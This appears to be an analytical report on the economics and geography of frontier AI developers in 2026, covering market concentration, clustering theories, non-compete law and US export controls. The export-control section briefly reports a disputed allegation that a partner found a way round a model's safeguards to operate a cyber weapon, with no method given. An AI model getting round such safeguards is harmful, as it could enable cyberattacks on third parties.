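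### The public listings of 2026

Frontier developers are starting to raise money by selling shares to the public. SpaceX acquired xAI early in 2026 in a merger that valued xAI at $250 billion, and in June SpaceX held the largest initial public offering in history, which raised $75 billion and valued the company at about $1.7 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed to list their shares. Huxiu reports that OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 and that Anthropic is seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion, but its figures may be unreliable, since the same article says SpaceX's sale raised only $8.6 billion.

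Once a company lists on the stock market, its value no longer counts towards the unicorn total, and the money it raises by selling more shares no longer counts as venture capital. The $75 billion SpaceX raised is therefore excluded from the $412.7 billion that US start-ups raised in the first half of 2026. Including it would lower the Bay Area's share from 77% to 66% if SpaceX is counted as a Texas company, or raise it to 81% if the whole sum is counted as Bay Area investment because SpaceX's AI subsidiary is in Palo Alto.

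The effect would be larger if OpenAI and Anthropic went public. If other funding stayed as it was in the first half of 2026, the Bay Area's share of US venture capital would fall to about 52%, even if neither company moved any employees. Anyone comparing venture figures from before and after the listings could mistake this drop for the industry spreading out.

PitchBook-NVCA expect the three listings together to produce more value than all sales and listings of US venture-backed companies since 2000. That supports the claim that the wealth is exceptional, at least by the standards of this century, but SpaceX's part of it comes largely from rockets and satellites. The listings will also spread ownership. Recent rule changes let stock indices add newly listed companies sooner, so funds that track those indices will have to buy the shares for savers around the world. Most of the developers'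 new owners could therefore live elsewhere even if the head offices do not move.

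## Why there are few frontier developers and why they cluster

Most of the money invested in AI laboratories went to two of them, although investors had dozens to choose from. The usual explanation is that a frontier model costs a great deal to build and little to serve to each additional customer. That would explain why there are few developers but not why they cluster, since the same costs could just as well have left three developers in three different countries.

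### The cost argument

Korinek and Vipra make the fullest case that costs limit the number of firms. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* they concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Their argument has five premises:

1. Training has a high fixed cost, which the developer pays before it sells anything. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train.
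2. Each extra use costs little. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of GPT-4o's output, which was probably close to its own cost.
3. One model can do many jobs. The same model can plan a holiday and check computer code, so a company that has paid for it can enter another line of business cheaply. Economists call this an economy of scope.
4. Users help to improve the product, because their conversations become training data.
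5. Compute, data and skilled staff are scarce, and the leaders already have much of the supply.

The premise about users is the weakest. A social network is useless without other members, but someone who uses ChatGPT gains almost nothing directly when a neighbour joins. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a revision of the earlier paper, adds that user data is not the main source of better models. It also cites work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that data can help firms that are behind, if each additional batch is worth much less than the one before.

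Scarce talent is a stronger barrier because it compounds the shortage of compute. Researchers prefer to work where they can run large experiments, so a developer with many chips can hire more easily. A newcomer usually has to recruit from the leaders and pay people extra to move to a company with a worse model.

Korinek and Vipra are less confident about monopoly in the revised paper. In September 2023 OpenAI had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, and Korinek and Vipra described competition as fierce, with prices barely covering the cost of running the models. In the published version (2025), they still conclude that economies of scale and scope may increase concentration in future.

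In 2023 they predicted very few leaders at the frontier and intense competition behind it. That is close to the pattern in August 2026, when two developers were within three months of the best model and eleven were within twelve months.

### How a fixed cost limits the number of firms

Suppose that customers spend $200 billion a year on frontier models, and that half of this is left after the developers have paid to run the models. Suppose also that staying at the frontier costs each developer $20 billion a year, however many customers it has. If the firms are the same size, the market can support at most:

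number of firms = (yearly sales × share left after running costs) ÷ yearly fixed cost per firm = (200 × 0.5) ÷ 20 = 5

If a sixth firm entered, each would have less than $17 billion to cover a cost of $20 billion. The limit on the number of firms depends on all three quantities.

| Case | Sales ($ billion) | Share left after running costs | Fixed cost per firm ($ billion) | Most firms the market can support |
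|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 50% | 20 | 5 |
| Sales double, fixed cost triples | 400 | 50% | 60 | 3 |
| Sales and fixed cost both triple | 600 | 50% | 60 | 5 |
| Price war | 200 | 20% | 20 | 2 |
| Better algorithms cut the fixed cost | 200 | 50% | 5 | 20 |

Korinek and Vipra are mainly unsure whether sales or fixed costs will grow faster. Rising training costs reduce the number of firms a market of a given size can support, but better models enlarge the market.

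A price war can leave a market with fewer firms, even though competition is fierce. If every developer sells at close to its running cost, none recovers the cost of training, and firms survive only as long as investors cover the losses. Korinek and Vipra link this pressure to three 2024 deals in which larger companies hired staff from the start-ups Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai. Microsoft, for example, hired Inflection's co-founders and most of its staff and paid $650 million for a licence.

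The last row assumes that developers keep the savings from better algorithms. They might instead spend the savings on a better model, which would push the fixed cost back up. The economist John Sutton analyzed the general case in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). Where firms can win customers by spending more on research or advertising, each firm spends more in a larger market, and the number of firms can stay small however large the market becomes.

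### Cheap models, copies and late entrants

DeepSeek said the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, a small fraction of what GPT-4 cost. The figure leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. Even so, a company that was not among the leaders built a competitive model for far less than one would expect from the cost argument.

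Followers can also save money through distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers. Stanford researchers trained a small model called Alpaca this way in 2023, using the outputs of a closed OpenAI model. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done the same with OpenAI's models. Distillation makes it cheaper to follow the leaders but helps much less in overtaking them, because a developer can only distill a model that already exists.

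The price customers pay for any given level of AI ability, as distinct from the cost of training, is also falling. Stewart (2026), in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that it has dropped faster for AI than for any earlier transformative technology, so a developer with last year's abilities soon has little to sell at a good price.

The success of late entrants is harder to explain if the market is a natural monopoly. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model was among the top three on the leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used. They conclude that anyone willing to spend enough can contest the market. That still limits entry to firms with very rich backers, and xAI stayed independent only until 2026, when SpaceX absorbed it.

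### Algorithmic progress and spending commitments

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cast doubt on the premise about training costs. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

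A rough calculation gives the cost of a training run that size. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. The run would therefore take:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, this comes to about $140 million. Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025, about 1.19 million H100-equivalents, could have done the work in two and a half days. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. They also cite a historical trend in which spending on such runs roughly tripled each year. On that trend, the compute to train a leading model in 2026 would have cost about $3.8 billion.

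Kaplan's figure covers only "most" models, which may leave out the largest. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the web forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, having used more. Other developers may also train on a larger scale. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which would cost about $1.3 billion by the same calculation. About half of the notable models in the underlying data have no estimate, including many of the newest leading models.

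Anthropic's financial commitments are far larger. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's filing in early November 2026 disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments, mostly for computing. A week later the total was $900.9 billion, with some payments due as late as 2045. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the earlier total was conditional or could be terminated.

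Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion annualized. The payments it owes over the next twelve months are slightly larger than that, so the company is relying on further growth.

The commitments are compatible with cheap training runs because most compute goes to other uses. Anthropic needs chips to answer its customers, and Korinek and Vipra assume in their second premise that this costs little. Each answer does cost little, but the total is very large. Anthropic's long contracts also make this something like a fixed cost, because it must pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

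Anthropic also needs compute to find the better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how research effort and compute for experiments combine:

speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose a newcomer matched a leader's research labour, which here includes work done by AI, but had a tenth of its compute for experiments. It would progress at 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of the leader's speed. To keep up, it would need six to seven times as much research labour as the leader. The exponents are estimates, but any model of this kind implies that algorithmic progress is itself expensive.

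In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, similarly attributes much of the recent improvement to algorithms but still calls compute an important foundation for research. He also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithm work.

Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop, in which the laboratory with the best internal model builds the next one faster. The evaluator METR found that research at Anthropic had accelerated over the past year, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half, because Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more compute. If the loop is strong, it could eventually produce the monopoly that Korinek and Vipra first predicted. The leading firms still overtake one another, so the loop has not yet been strong enough to shut any of them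 out.

The eleven developers within a year of the frontier show that the price of one training run no longer keeps a well-funded company out. But staying in front requires continual large-scale research, and the cost of that seems to limit the leaders to two or three. The need for this research also makes unpublished knowledge more valuable, which may partly explain why companies want to be near one another.

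### Marshall's three mechanisms

The English economist Alfred Marshall explained in *Principles of Economics* (1890) why firms in one trade often gather in one town. Being near others in the same field raises productivity, an effect economists now call agglomeration. Marshall described three sources of it.

A shared pool of workers lets employers find people with rare skills quickly and lets workers whose employer fails find another job without moving house. Both benefits matter in frontier AI, because only a few thousand people have the relevant experience and a laboratory's fortunes can change within months.

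Specialised suppliers set up where they have many customers. The Bay Area has chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD, companies that prepare training data, and lawyers who know the industry. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists two outside law firms, one in Palo Alto and one in Redwood City. But access to these suppliers probably explains little of the clustering, because the supplies that cost the most, computing and electricity, come from Texas, Indiana and Tennessee.

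Marshall's third source is the spread of knowledge. In an industrial town, he wrote, the mysteries of the trade are "as it were in the air". Frontier developers try hard to keep their knowledge secret. When METR examined Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

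Secrecy could weaken or strengthen the case for clustering. Before late 2022, most laboratories published their methods, and a researcher in Toronto could read them as easily as one in San Francisco. Now researchers share much of the useful knowledge only by changing jobs or talking to friends at other companies, and both are easier within one region. Nobody seems to have measured how much knowledge passes between laboratories this way.

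### Moretti's study of inventors

The best evidence that large clusters make people more productive comes from patents. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 American inventors over time and defined a cluster as all inventors working in the same field and city.

Enrico Moretti, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the output of the same inventors before and after they moved. He did this because talented inventors may choose to live in large clusters, so comparing cities would not show whether the clusters themselves raise output. Inventors produced more after moving to a larger cluster, and their output had not been rising beforehand, which makes it less likely that they moved because their careers were already improving.

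Moretti also used the decline of Kodak as a test. Kodak dominated the high-tech cluster in Rochester, New York, which shrank when digital cameras destroyed the company's business. Rochester inventors who worked at other companies and outside photography then became about a fifth less productive than similar inventors elsewhere. They had not moved or changed employer, so the shrinking cluster is the most likely cause.

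The main estimate is an elasticity of about 0.07, meaning that a cluster 10% larger goes with about 0.7% more patents per inventor each year. The effect of larger differences is:

- twice the size: 2^0.0676 ≈ 1.05, or 5% more patents
- ten times the size: 10^0.0676 ≈ 1.17, or 17% more patents

These gains are small compared with the concentration they may have helped produce. The ten largest clusters had 69% of American inventors in computer science, 77% in semiconductors and 59% in biology.

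For a frontier developer, a gain of 17% could still be worth a lot of money. If it applies to AI researchers and is equivalent to having 17% more research labour, Tadepalli's formula gives 9% faster progress. To get the same improvement from compute alone, the company would need about 21% more, or $2.1 billion for every $10 billion it spends on research compute. Office rent is far less. At $100 per square foot a year, Anthropic's 420,000-square-foot tower would cost $42 million annually.

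The calculation extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Moretti's data end in 2007, patents are a poor measure of work that companies keep secret, and several developers already have research offices in London or Zurich, which are large clusters too. Moving from a small town to San Francisco might bring a gain of this size, but moving from London would probably bring less.

### Klepper's spinoffs

Steven Klepper, an American economist who studied how industries develop, thought that a cluster could form even if companies gained nothing from being near one another. A spinoff is a company founded by people who left an existing firm in the same industry. In Klepper's account, the process works like this:

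1. A successful firm starts in some place, perhaps for accidental reasons.
2. Its employees learn how to run such a business, and they learn more than employees of weaker firms do.
3. Some of them leave, often because they disagree with the management, and start companies of their own.
4. They stay in the area, because their homes, families and likely recruits are there.
5. The best of the new companies become parents in turn.

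In *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit* (2007), Klepper tested whether Detroit itself made early car companies more productive. If it did, all companies there should have done better than companies elsewhere. Klepper found that the advantage belonged mainly to spinoffs from the leading local firms. Detroit companies without such parents did no better than similar companies in other cities.

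The history of the AI laboratories looks much like Klepper's model. Anthropic even began with a disagreement. According to Korinek and Vipra, its founders left OpenAI because they objected to that company's increasingly commercial direction.

| Developer | Founded | Where leading founders had worked | Where it settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Google, Mountain View (Ilya Sutskever); Stripe, San Francisco (Greg Brockman) | San Francisco |
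| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI, San Francisco (Dario and Daniela Amodei and their co-founders) | San Francisco |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | 2023 | OpenAI (Elon Musk, as co-founder); Google and DeepMind (several others) | Palo Alto |
| Mistral | 2023 | DeepMind and Meta, Paris offices | Paris |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou | Hangzhou |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco (Ilya Sutskever) | Palo Alto and Tel Aviv |
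| Thinking Machines | 2025 | OpenAI, San Francisco (Mira Murati) | San Francisco |

Founders seem to start companies near their last workplace, whether or not it is in California. Mistral is especially useful evidence because its founders had worked in the Paris offices of two Bay Area companies and started the new company in Paris. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and stayed in the city.

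Google has been the other major source of founders. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and all eight authors later left the company. Several founded AI start-ups, including Character.ai and Adept in the Bay Area and Cohere in Toronto, where Google also had a laboratory.

Google, Meta and OpenAI fit the theory poorly, because none began as a spinoff of another AI laboratory in the ordinary sense. Google grew out of Stanford University, and Mark Zuckerberg moved Facebook from Massachusetts to Palo Alto in its first year. OpenAI hired Sutskever from Google but drew its money and its other founders from the wider technology industry. Spinoffs can explain why one laboratory in San Francisco became several, but not why the older companies were in the region to begin with.

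### Non-compete agreements

In many American states, an employer can stop staff from founding a spinoff by having them sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to join or start a rival for a year or more after leaving. California has refused to enforce almost all such agreements since 1872. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology cluster around Boston, where courts enforced non-competes.

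Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested the idea in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006). They found that college-educated men in the valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates were similarly high in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that the cause is the law rather than something peculiar to the valley. Outside the computer industry, however, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, so the law does not raise mobility in every industry.

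A change in Michigan law provides better evidence of cause and effect. In 1985 the state repealed its ban on non-competes, apparently by accident, as part of a wider reform of competition law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors in Michigan then changed employers about 8% less often than inventors in comparable states.

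These studies show that the law affects how freely people move, but not that it creates clusters. North Dakota also refuses to enforce non-competes and has no comparable technology industry, while Los Angeles has the same law as San Francisco but far fewer frontier developers. Washington State allows non-competes for well-paid staff, yet Microsoft and Amazon are based there. A ban on non-competes therefore seems to help an existing cluster grow, which fits Klepper's account.

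Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year, during which it continued to pay them. That is a long delay in a field where leads rarely reach three months. By contrast, a researcher who leaves Google in Mountain View can join a competitor immediately, although trade-secret law still forbids taking confidential files.

### Investors, and the forces that push firms out

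Venture investors like to be near the companies they back, because they sit on boards, recruit managers and hear about new companies through people they know. In *Syndication Networks and the Spatial Distribution of Venture Capital Investments* (2001), Sorenson and Stuart found that a venture firm was about twice as likely to invest in a company ten miles away as in one a hundred miles away. The Bay Area has so many venture firms that this preference alone would give its start-ups an advantage.

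Frontier developers fit the pattern of local investment less well. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran a cryptocurrency exchange in the Bahamas, led the next. Lightspeed, a venture firm based in Menlo Park, led the first round for Mistral when the Paris company was a few weeks old. Investors seem willing to fund distant companies when the investment is this large. Proximity to investors probably matters more for the many smaller companies around the laboratories.

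Frontier developers also have reasons to leave the Bay Area. High rents and salaries push companies out of expensive regions, but they matter less to a business that spends tens of billions of dollars on compute. Competition for staff is a more serious problem. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Employees are harder to keep when they can accept such an offer without moving house, and they take knowledge to their new employer. A developer that is ahead of its neighbours has more to lose than to gain from this movement of staff, yet the leaders have signed longer leases in San Francisco.

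Some talented people will not or cannot move to California, for family reasons or because they lack a visa, so developers open offices abroad. Under Klepper's theory, those offices could also produce spinoffs. David Silver, a leading researcher at Google DeepMind in London, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in the same city.

### Which account fits best

Klepper's account fits the founding of the newer American laboratories best, and Marshall's is needed to explain the setting in which they began. Among the five large American developers, Anthropic and SpaceXAI can be treated as offshoots of OpenAI. That leaves three separate choices of location, by Google, Meta and OpenAI. If each had picked a place at random in proportion to jobs, the probability that all three would be in the Bay Area is:

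0.02³ = 0.000008, or eight in a million

This is much more likely than the few in a billion for five independent choices, but still far too unlikely to be chance. The probability is much higher if the companies went where the skilled workers were. It is about 2% using the 27% share of the AI workforce that CSET found in San Francisco, and about 7% using the 42% share of AI hiring that VTS found in the whole region. The companies' own growth accounts for part of those shares, so the true figures should be lower. But an older technology cluster followed by a round of spinoffs could plausibly have produced today's concentration, even if frontier laboratories have no special need to be close together.

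The evidence on whether location matters is mixed. Moonshot and Alibaba, both in China, were within five months of the frontier in August 2026, so a company can get close to it from outside the Bay Area. Meta has been in the Bay Area for two decades and still trailed both of them. The French company Mistral was more than nineteen months behind, even though its founders came from strong AI companies. This is what one would expect if location mattered, but Mistral also had much less money, and it is only one company.

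A better test would be to follow researchers who move from a company's London office to its San Francisco office, as Moretti followed inventors, and see whether they contribute more after the move. Agglomeration predicts that they would, while Klepper's theory predicts little change. Only the companies have the records to do this, since outsiders can no longer judge a researcher's work from publications.

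Another test would be the failure of a large developer. If OpenAI shrank as Kodak did, Marshall's account implies that Anthropic and its neighbours would become less productive, beyond any effect of losing customers or funding. Klepper's account implies that they would be largely unaffected and might gain by hiring OpenAI's staff. New laboratories will provide evidence sooner. If founders who leave the developers' offices in London, Zurich and Paris reach the frontier without moving, what they inherit from a good parent firm matters more than location. If they have to move to San Francisco to catch up, the city itself offers something they could not get at home.

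## What would count as a precedent

Choosing the criteria for a historical comparison after looking at the cases can make almost any industry seem unprecedented. The table therefore lists five tests set in advance, with the threshold for each and the position of frontier AI in late 2026.

| Test | Bar for a match | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leading firms' share of world output | Three firms with more than half | At least about 58% of revenue; every record-setting model from March 2023 to August 2026 |
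| Leading metropolitan area's share of world output | One area with more than half | About 90% of revenue by head office, perhaps half by staff, none of the five largest data centres |
| Strategic treatment | A state accepted real costs to secure the technology, deny it to rivals or control it | Yes, since June 2026 for the models themselves |
| Control | Private firms decided what to make and whom to supply | Mostly private, but the US government has stopped sales |
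| Length of the lead | At least four years | Just under four years for the three leading firms |

The bar for both firms and places is half because leaders above that level produce more than the rest of the world combined. The 58% figure for the top three firms is a lower bound. In the earlier revenue estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic earned 50 units each and six Chinese firms earned 10 in total, so the top three's share is smallest if Google, Meta and SpaceXAI also earned 50 each (150 ÷ 260). The 90% figure for the Bay Area counts all five American companies as based there.

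An earlier technology refutes the four-premise version of the claim if it meets the tests for firms, place and strategic treatment. The tests for control and duration measure how closely it matches frontier AI. A weapons programme that one government ran from one town might refute the claim as worded, but we would learn little from it about how private companies behave when they hold such a technology.

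### Errors of comparison

Industrial histories often give a city's share of national output, which can be much larger than its share of world output. If a city made 90% of a country's goods and the country made 40% of the world's, the city made 36% of the world's. In August 2026, the Bay Area had all six American AI developers within a year of the frontier, but only six of the eleven worldwide. American figures are also a poor guide to what is normal elsewhere. *Is innovation (increasingly) concentrated in large cities?* (Fritsch and Wyrwich, 2020) compared 14 developed countries and found that the United States and South Korea were extreme outliers in how much of their patenting took place in large cities.

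An industry's age also affects the comparison, because young industries are usually more concentrated than mature ones. Most people first used a large language model after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the fair comparison is with an earlier industry's first decade. Comparing frontier AI with the car or computer industry half a century after it began would make AI's concentration look more unusual than it is.

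Figures for an old manufacturing centre usually count the goods its factories produced. The nearest equivalent for AI is the work done in data centres, most of which happens far from California. A historian could compare production with production or head offices with head offices, but comparing one industry's head offices with another's factories would exaggerate the difference in whichever direction the historian wanted.

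A narrow definition also raises concentration. "Machine learning" covers thousands of companies and "frontier models" about a dozen, so frontier models should be compared with the most advanced part of an older industry. Adding conditions also makes a case look more unusual. If three in ten important technologies meet any given condition, and the conditions are independent, then 0.3³, or about 3 in 100, meet three of them, and 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400, meet five. In a list of 100 technologies, one that met all five would probably look unique even though none of its features was rare. Real conditions overlap, so matches are more common than this, but the calculation is still a good reason to report near misses as well as full matches.

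Records in dollars are weak evidence because economies grow. An economy that grows by 5% a year, including inflation, is about 130 times as large after a century, so a boom of the same relative size would be about 130 times as large in dollars. The Economist's claim about wealth therefore needs a separate test, such as measuring the value created as a share of world output at the time.

### How concentrated new technologies are at birth

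The best evidence on what is normal comes from Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, who traced 1,286 technologies from their origins to the jobs that used them. Their method had four main steps:

1. They searched about three million US patents, with application years from 1976 to 2014, for two-word phrases that were not in common use before 1970 and appeared in heavily cited patents.
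2. They used the structure of Wikipedia articles to separate technologies from new problems and management terms.
3. They dated each technology to the start of its first sustained rise in patenting. Its "pioneer locations" are the leading urban areas that together produced at least half of its patents in the next ten years.
4. They looked for the same phrases in some 200 million job advertisements, mostly from 2010 to 2019, and in 321,373 calls between listed companies and their investors. About 51 million of the advertisements mentioned at least one of the technologies.

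The number of mentions in investor calls served as a measure of economic impact. Technologies with more impact had more concentrated origins.

| What the figure covers | Share of the top five urban areas |
|---|---|
| All workers | 18.9% |
| College graduates | 22.5% |
| All patents | 32.4% |
| Patents mentioning a new technology | 33.3% |
| The same, for technologies in more than 100 investor calls | 42.1% |
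| The same, for technologies in 500 or more calls | 46.5% |

The five areas for new technologies were San Jose, San Francisco, New York, Seattle and Boston. Among the 276 technologies with more than 100 mentions, the Bay Area accounted for 28.7% of all pioneer locations, and the corridor from Boston to Washington for another 27.6%.

It is therefore no surprise that the Bay Area pioneered frontier AI, but it is more unusual for nearly all the leading American developers to be there. Machine learning, which the study dates to 1994, had four pioneer locations: New York, Seattle, San Jose and San Francisco. The contrast is partly due to the narrower definition of frontier AI, and partly to the study's use of patents, which in a broad field come from many more firms than the handful that train frontier models.

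To measure how jobs spread, Kalyani and colleagues compared each area's share of a technology's job advertisements with its share of all advertisements. They then calculated the coefficient of variation of this ratio, its standard deviation divided by its mean, across 917 urban areas. A technology spread in proportion to all jobs would score 0. If every advertisement were in one area, the score would be:

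√(917 − 1) ≈ 30

The high-impact technologies scored 5.58 on average in the year they emerged. A technology would get the same score if it were equally common, relative to all jobs, in about 29 of the 917 areas and absent from the rest. So new technologies usually start out concentrated, but in dozens of places. Frontier AI might score much higher if anyone could count its researchers by city, but the two scores would not be fully comparable, because the advertisements also include jobs that only use a technology.

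The spread is slow. Concentration fell by 18.5% in the first decade. The economists estimated 54 years until complete dispersion when they followed the same technologies over time, and 82 years when they compared high-impact technologies of different ages. Both estimates come from extending a straight line well beyond the data, which include little on technologies more than 30 years old.

Pioneer locations kept an advantage for an estimated 45 years in jobs that usually need a degree and 31 years in low-skill jobs. Most of the spread to other places came from jobs using a technology, while research, development and production stayed near the pioneer locations. Frontier AI research is in California, but much of the physical production is already in other states. If the research follows the usual pattern, the Bay Area could keep a lead for decades, so a four-year lead is too short to be evidence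 of anything exceptional.

### American invention since 1866

*150 years of the geography of innovation* (Andrews and Whalley, 2021) measures how concentrated invention as a whole has been over a longer period, using a database of US patents from 1836 to 2016 that gives each inventor's town. Andrews and Whalley assigned every patent to a present-day county, so that boundary changes would not distort the results, and grouped the counties into commuting zones. They then applied Ellison and Glaeser's dartboard method, with population in place of jobs.

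Concentration fell from the end of the Civil War until about 1905, then levelled off or rose slightly until 1945. It fell again until about 1990, then rose rapidly, and by 2016 it was roughly back to its level in the decades after the Civil War. Andrews and Whalley conclude that today's concentration is "not unprecedented".

That finding indicates that American invention as a whole has been at least this concentrated before, but it doesn't show whether any single technology has. If ten equally large technologies each came entirely from a different city, each city would have only 10% of all patents, even though every technology was concentrated in one city. The data also end before large language models became a business, and cover only patents filed in the United States.

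Software accounts for part of the recent rise in concentration. In *Winner Takes All*, Chattergoon and Kerr found that software patents had grown to about half of all US patents and were highly concentrated in technology centres. As a new kind of software, AI would therefore probably be more concentrated than the average new technology, even if nothing else about it were special.

The leading places also change. Six commuting zones made up the top 1% in 1866, and all six were still among the top seven in 1940. Over the next 75 years, a zone's earlier share of patents became a much weaker predictor of its later share. By 2016 the West Coast was nearly as dominant among the top zones as the Northeast had been in 1866. A region's lead can last for generations, but the American record gives no reason to think it is permanent.

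### What makes a technology strategic

Politicians and companies often call a technology strategic when they want money or protection for it. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a stricter definition with three factors:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's military or economic value. An externality is a benefit or harm to people other than the buyer and seller, which leads private firms to produce too much or too little of the asset. Nationalization here means how much those effects favour one nation over its rivals, and has nothing to do with state ownership. Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Bread, for example, is important but not strategic, because an ordinary market supplies it well enough.

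Ding and Dafoe describe three ways an asset can meet the definition, and frontier AI fits each to some extent. In the cumulative form, early leaders gain advantages that are hard to overcome, as may happen if AI speeds up AI research. In the infrastructure form, a technology benefits many other industries and the armed forces, as a general-purpose model could. In the dependency form, a foreign power can cut off supplies, a risk every foreign customer of an American developer faces. But cumulative advantages tend to fade as a technology matures, and Chinese developers are within five months of the frontier, which already limits how far the benefits belong to one country.

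The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* assesses strategic importance by national security, effects on the whole economy and long-term innovation. It measures a country's exposure to a supplier separately, which is useful because a country can depend on a foreign product that has little strategic importance.

For past cases, however, it is easier to find out what governments did than to score abstract qualities. The test in the table is therefore whether a state accepted real drawbacks, such as lost exports or a dispute with its own companies, and speeches and strategy papers don't count.

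### The export controls of June 2026

The United States took several such steps within a month. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber skills to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The arrangement is voluntary, and the order prohibits using it to create a licensing requirement.

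The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as a strategic asset, and compares this approach with the oversight of lasers, sensors and other goods with both civilian and military uses. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president also told security agencies to work with industry to give their staff broad access to the most advanced models.

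On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the company had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

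The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that would let someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

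Lawyers doubted whether the department had this power. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who uses a model over the internet never receives its parameters or code, and that earlier rules treated cloud computing as a service outside export control. The government could answer that distillation lets customers copy much of a model's ability.

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented, but the only new element was restricting the use of a model that stayed on its developer's own servers. The same department has controlled exports of encryption software for decades, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes, so American officials have long treated some software as strategic.

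The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then OpenAI had agreed, under government pressure, to release GPT-5.6 at first only to customers that officials had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure. In early August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers are not really free to refuse.

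The directive against Anthropic is weak evidence by itself. It lasted 18 days and covered one company, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. The case for calling frontier AI strategic is stronger when the directive is considered with the limits on GPT-5.6, the government's early access and the older controls on sales of advanced chips to China. Frontier AI passes the test because the government tried to secure the technology, deny it to foreigners and control its release, at some cost to American firms.

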